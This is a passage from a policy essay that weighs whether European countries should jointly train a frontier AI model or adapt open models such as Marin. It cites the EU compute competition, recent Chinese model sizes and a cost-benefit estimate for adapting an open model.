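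The EU competition shows that a joint body can act more quickly when it already has the machines and the authority to decide. The Commission chose the winner about four months after opening the competition. Even so, newer models have far exceeded its minimum of 400 billion parameters, which was meant to put the model at the frontier. In June the Chinese company Meituan announced a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion. More parameters don't always make a better model, which is a reason to set targets for what a model can do rather than for its size.

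Larger partnerships depend on data centres that haven't been built yet. The OECD.AI article expected five gigafactories by 2027, but bidding for the large sites closed only in December 2026. Grimm, in *Compute für alle*, thinks capitals such as Berlin, Paris and Oslo are more likely than Brussels to take the bold decisions that new data centres need. Distributed training could build on these national decisions, because countries that were ready could start a training run and let others join later.

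Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that members would probably need to invest far more to keep up with the frontier. One €5 billion model would soon be out of date, so governments would have to commit to paying for a series. Abecassis and colleagues also suggest concentrating on areas where scale matters less, such as reliability. ECFR's *Capability club* similarly recommends joint research on other approaches, for example AI for robots.

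In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that countries that want real independence have to compete using methods already known to work, and calls anything else "sovereignty theatre". This is persuasive if the goal is to match OpenAI's next model, since an untested approach may fail. But a reliable model for hospitals or courts could be worth building even if it never reaches the frontier.

### Adapting an open model instead

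Countries could also download an existing open model and train it further on their own languages and documents. If this cost the five countries €100 million in total and gave each of them 80% of the benefit of a shared model, or €1.6 billion, their combined net gain would be €7.9 billion, compared with €5 billion from building their own.

The main risk of adapting an open model is that good open models stop appearing. Assuming an adapted model would then be worthless, building a shared model is the better choice only if the chance that they stop appearing is above about 36%. The choice also depends heavily on the quality of the adapted model. If it gave only half the benefit of a shared model, building would be slightly better even without that risk.

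Leicht wrote in June, just after the ban on Fable 5, that evidence was accumulating for the worst case, in which frontier AI matters and the United States can't be relied on to supply it. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike responds to a popular scenario about Europe's decline that makes a similar argument. In that scenario, open models don't save Europe because the United States and China both ban them. Frederike objects that the scenario ignores what Europe would lose if it spent billions on such assumptions and they turned out to be wrong.

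Outsiders can't inspect how companies trained most open models, including Moonshot's K3, and this is a stronger reason for countries to build a shared model than the Fable ban. The ban is a good reason for governments to want weights on their own machines, but they can already run open models there.

Marin, an American project, may offer a way around this problem. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model whose developers publish their code, experiments and training logs as they go. The model exceeds the EU's minimum size, and a foundation founded by Jensen Huang and his wife donated the compute. The first and longest stage of training was due to finish on 1 December. If the model is good, European countries could adapt it and use their own compute for the languages and subjects it handles badly.

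The countries could also keep practising joint training on small models, as Palanciyan and colleagues did. This would be much cheaper than building a frontier model now. But if the supply of open models stopped, they would still have to find the chips and train a large model, which could take a year or more.
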